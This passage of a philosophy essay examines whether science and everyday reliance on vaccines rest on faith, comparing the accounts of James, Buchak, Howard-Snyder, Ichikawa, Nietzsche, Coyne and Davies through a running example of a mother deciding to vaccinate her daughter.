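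Another of James's arguments applies more directly to scientists. We want to believe truths and avoid errors, but these aims conflict, because believing everything would mean accepting every error along with every truth, and believing nothing would mean missing every truth. James thought evidence can't tell us how to balance the two aims, so Clifford's strict rule also depends on a choice that goes beyond the evidence.

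Scientists do have to make this choice. Many social scientists accept a result if it passes the usual 5% significance test. Before physicists announced the Higgs boson in 2012, they wanted a signal so strong that chance would produce it only about once in 3.5 million tries if there were no such particle. Neither group got its standard from observation. James was right about this, but choosing a standard is different from believing a claim about the world. The physicists stated their standard openly, and a more cautious reader could see the same data and wait for more.

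### Committing without more evidence

In *Reason and Faith*, Lara Buchak argues that faith has less to do with belief than with a decision to stop looking for evidence. On her account, a person has faith in a claim if she wants it to be true, is willing to take a risk on it, decides to act without first looking for more evidence, and sticks to that decision when some new evidence goes against it. She may still read about the subject out of interest, as long as her decision doesn't depend on what she finds.

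Buchak argues that this can be sensible when three conditions hold:

- The person already has a lot of evidence and is fairly confident.
- She doesn't expect any further evidence to count conclusively against the claim.
- Waiting would be costly, or she is averse to risk.

Suppose the mother is 99% sure that the vaccine is safe. She values vaccination at 10 if it is safe and at −100 if it isn't. If she vaccinates today, the expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9. If she waits a year for a perfect study and then vaccinates only if the vaccine is safe, the expected value is 9.9, minus the loss from the delay. She should therefore vaccinate today if the loss from a year without protection is greater than 1, as it surely is when measles is spreading. Real studies are imperfect, which makes waiting even less attractive. A cautious person might also worry that a misleading result would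 lead her to reject a good vaccine.

On Buchak's account, the mother has faith in her doctor's advice once she stops asking for second opinions. People can also have faith in a theory if they use it without testing it. A nurse who gives vaccinations no longer asks whether antibodies exist, while a researcher may be measuring how long they last. The account also covers induction, since nobody waits for more evidence about induction before relying on it. But to meet Buchak's first condition, a person would need a lot of evidence that induction will keep working, which she can get only by induction. The account therefore doesn't show a sceptic that faith in induction is reasonable.

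Scientists also keep theories in the face of contrary evidence. Astronomers knew for more than half a century that Newton's theory gave the wrong motion for Mercury, and they went on using it. Buchak describes how the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos explained this kind of behaviour. Kuhn thought that scientists may come to a framework by historical accident and hold it dogmatically until a crisis forces them to abandon it. Lakatos thought they often have good reasons to prefer one framework, such as its record of predicting new facts. The astronomers' behaviour fits Lakatos better. Newton's theory had led them to Neptune, and they spent those decades looking for Vulcan, a planet that would have explained Mercury's motion.

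Howard-Snyder (2013), in *Propositional Faith*, agrees that faith has to survive setbacks but denies that it requires belief. In his view, someone has faith that something is so if she thinks it would be good, wants it to be so, takes some positive attitude to its truth, and is resilient when new evidence counts against it. The positive attitude may be only a working assumption. For example, in 2010 he set out to walk 2,655 miles from Mexico to Canada. After 500 miles he had no idea how likely he was to finish, but he headed north every morning on the assumption that he would.

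A resilient person can still take evidence into account. Howard-Snyder imagines a supporter of Barack Obama who reads bad news, becomes less sure that Obama will win, and keeps talking to undecided voters every week. The mother might likewise read an alarming story about vaccines, feel slightly less sure and still keep the appointment.

Howard-Snyder also rejects the popular definition of faith as belief without evidence, which he finds in Steven Pinker and Alex Rosenberg. If a specialist tells a girl that her father, who has cancer, will very probably live to walk her down the aisle, she has good evidence that he will, but she can still have faith that he will. If Howard-Snyder is right, the evidence for vaccines isn't enough to show that the mother has no faith in them.

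However, Howard-Snyder's account excludes many scientific conclusions because they are unwelcome. Doctors accept that smoking causes lung cancer, but they don't want it to be true. Climate scientists who forecast a hotter world would mostly be glad to be wrong. On this account, they can't have faith in their conclusions, however firmly they hold them.

The accounts give quite different answers about the mother:

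| Account of faith | Induction | The theory of vaccination | The doctor's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm belief in religious claims | No | No | No |
| Belief on God's authority | No | No | No |
| Belief on anyone's authority | No | Yes, if she learned it from others | Yes |
| Trust in someone who could betray her | No | No | Yes |
| Venture on a question that evidence can't settle | Perhaps, but she can't opt out | No | No |
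| Acting without seeking more evidence | Yes | Yes, unless she is testing it | Yes, once she stops asking |
| Resilient commitment to something she wants to be true | Yes | Yes, because it is good news | Yes, because it is welcome |

Relying on her doctor's word meets the most definitions of faith, but relying on the theory of vaccination meets several too. If the doctor had told her that her daughter was seriously ill, the last answer in the table would be "no", even though she would be relying on the same doctor in the same way. That is a good reason not to use any of these accounts to test whether someone's reliance is reasonable.

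### The case for using the word widely

The philosopher Jonathan Jenkins Ichikawa (2018) thinks faith is everywhere and often reasonable. *Faith and Epistemology* gives the example of the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass-floored bridge from which visitors can look thousands of feet down. Hundreds of thousands of people have walked on it and none has fallen. A visitor may know this and still feel terrified. If she steps onto the glass anyway, Ichikawa says, she puts faith in the bridge, even though she has excellent evidence that it is safe and is in no real danger.

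He therefore disagrees with Buchak that faith requires a risk, and with Howard-Snyder, who thinks faith is compatible with good evidence but not with the best possible evidence. For Ichikawa, faith means relying on your judgement when it would be natural to feel uneasy about it. The unease may come from a fear of heights, or from noticing that you can't defend a way of reasoning without using it. So he thinks people who know Hume's argument and still make inductions have faith in induction, and that they are right to.

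Ichikawa says the same about his own belief that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine doesn't cause autism. He isn't a medical expert and takes the word of people who are. He expects that a determined opponent would reject their studies as the work of the drug industry, and that he would have no neutral way to answer. If the opponent then accused him of having faith in doctors, he would agree but deny that this makes him irrational.

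He seems too pessimistic about finding common ground. Most people who distrust vaccines accept that comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children is a good way to find out whether a vaccine harms them. In 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on more than 650,000 Danish children and found that autism was no more common among those who had received the MMR vaccine than among those who had not. An opponent may still question who paid for the study, but that is a question about evidence that people can investigate.

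Ichikawa says that some faith is reasonable and some is not. To show how easily a bad rule can support itself, he uses the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers "P" from "if P, then Q" and "Q". If this form of argument is valid, then at least one form of argument is valid. At least one is, so by the fallacy itself, the fallacy is valid. Someone could have faith in this rule as others have faith in deduction, and be wrong. He also doubts that belief in God is a reasonable starting point, though he admits that he can't prove this to a believer like Plantinga without assuming part of what they disagree about.

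His use of the word has the advantage of letting people admit that their reasoning has unproved starting points without feeling that they have lost the argument. But it also makes "science is a faith" a much less interesting claim. Ichikawa prefers to say that we can correctly call something faith whenever the people talking treat doubts about it as natural. On that view, the mother's reliance on her doctor might be faith when she argues with a sceptical neighbour but not when she mentions the appointment to her sister, even though the vaccine and her reasons are the same in both conversations.

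### Whether wanting the truth is a faith

In section 344 of *The Gay Science*, added in 1887, Friedrich Nietzsche argued that science also rests on a faith. He observed that scientists are supposed to treat every conviction as a provisional hypothesis, but he thought that to accept this discipline they must already be convinced that truth matters more than anything else.

Nietzsche considered whether this will to truth could be simple prudence, since it is often dangerous to be deceived. He answered that nobody could know in advance that truth is always more useful than error, and that both seem useful in life. He concluded that the will to truth must be a moral commitment not to deceive anyone, including oneself. He traced it to Plato and to the Christian belief that truth is divine, and said that even godless seekers of knowledge draw on that belief.

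Coyne's essay *Comment*, first published by Slate in 2013, rejects the idea that science depends on a faith in the value of truth. He calls valuing truth a preference. He argues that people want to know what is right because what is wrong usually doesn't work, and that nobody says plumbing rests on a faith that pipes should not leak.

This is a good answer for practical matters such as plumbing, but Nietzsche had already accepted that truth is often useful. He was writing about people who want the truth whatever the consequences. Suppose a woman's father had Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that has no cure. A test can tell her whether she will develop it, and many people in her position choose not to take it. If she declines, she isn't rejecting science, and she may believe everything her doctor tells her about the disease. A scientist who insisted that she ought to want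 the result would be expressing the kind of commitment Nietzsche described.

Nietzsche's argument may therefore be right about some scientists, and perhaps about what makes them careful. But other people can rely on their results without sharing their commitment to truth for its own sake. The mother wants the truth about the vaccine because she doesn't want her daughter to catch measles. And researchers have to show their colleagues the data whether they have that commitment or want a promotion.

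### Two senses of one word

Coyne's main complaint in the same essay is that "science is based on faith" is a "word trick". He compares a Christian who has faith that he will join his friends in heaven with a patient who has faith that penicillin will cure her strep throat. Following the philosopher Walter Kaufmann, he defines the Christian's kind of faith as confident belief without enough evidence to convince every reasonable person. The patient's confidence is based on tests and repeated experience showing that penicillin almost always kills the bacteria.

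The distinction is sound, and it covers both well-tested theories and experts with good records, but it doesn't separate scientists from religious people as neatly as Coyne suggests. A physicist who is convinced that string theory is true has faith by Kaufmann's definition, because many reasonable physicists are not convinced. Coyne adds that scientists never say they have faith in electrons, but that shows only which words they prefer.

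Coyne also quotes Daniel Sarewitz, who wrote that for people unable to follow the mathematics, belief in the Higgs boson "is an act of faith, not of rationality". Most people do believe in the particle on the word of physicists, which is faith in the broad sense of belief on testimony. It does not follow that their belief is not rational. Sarewitz would also need to show that taking an expert's word is irrational, which Hardwig gave good reasons to deny.

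Davies's argument makes a similar shift. In *Taking Science on Faith* he argues roughly as follows:

1. Religion is based on faith.
2. Scientists have faith that nature is orderly.
3. So both religion and science are based on faith.

In the first line, "faith" means belief without evidence, which Davies says religion treats as a virtue. In the second, it means confidence supported by past success. The conclusion sounds striking only because readers carry over the first meaning.

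The argument is no better if "faith" has a single meaning throughout. If that meaning is belief without evidence, the second line means that scientists have no evidence of order in nature, which contradicts Davies's own remark that this faith has been justified so far. If it is confidence, everything he says may be true, but the conclusion is only that religious people and scientists are both confident of something, as other people are too.

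A critic can avoid the shift by combining Hume's problem with something like Bishop's account:

1. A person has faith if she commits herself in practice to a claim that no independent evidence supports.
2. Anyone who relies on science commits herself in practice to the uniformity principle.
3. No independent evidence supports the uniformity principle, because any evidence about unobserved cases already assumes it.
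4. So anyone who relies on science has faith.

This argument is valid and uses "faith" in the same sense throughout. Its second and third lines are hard to deny. Papineau could reply that induction has passed a test it might have failed, but he would agree that the test isn't independent.

The first argument is easier to resist. Its definition of faith leaves out choice, which James thought essential and which Bishop finds missing from our belief in an external world. It also leaves out trust, hope and any effect on how a person lives, which many believers would consider the most important parts of their faith. A critic may still define faith this way, as Ichikawa would, and the argument then succeeds.

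But this conclusion applies only to the uniformity principle. It doesn't show that the mother has faith in antibodies or in her doctor, because once she accepts the principle she has plenty of evidence about both. Nor does it make the principle equivalent to a scripture, since readers of scripture need the principle too. And if she cancelled the appointment because she thought vaccines rest on faith, she would still rely on the principle when she expected her daughter to be safe at home.
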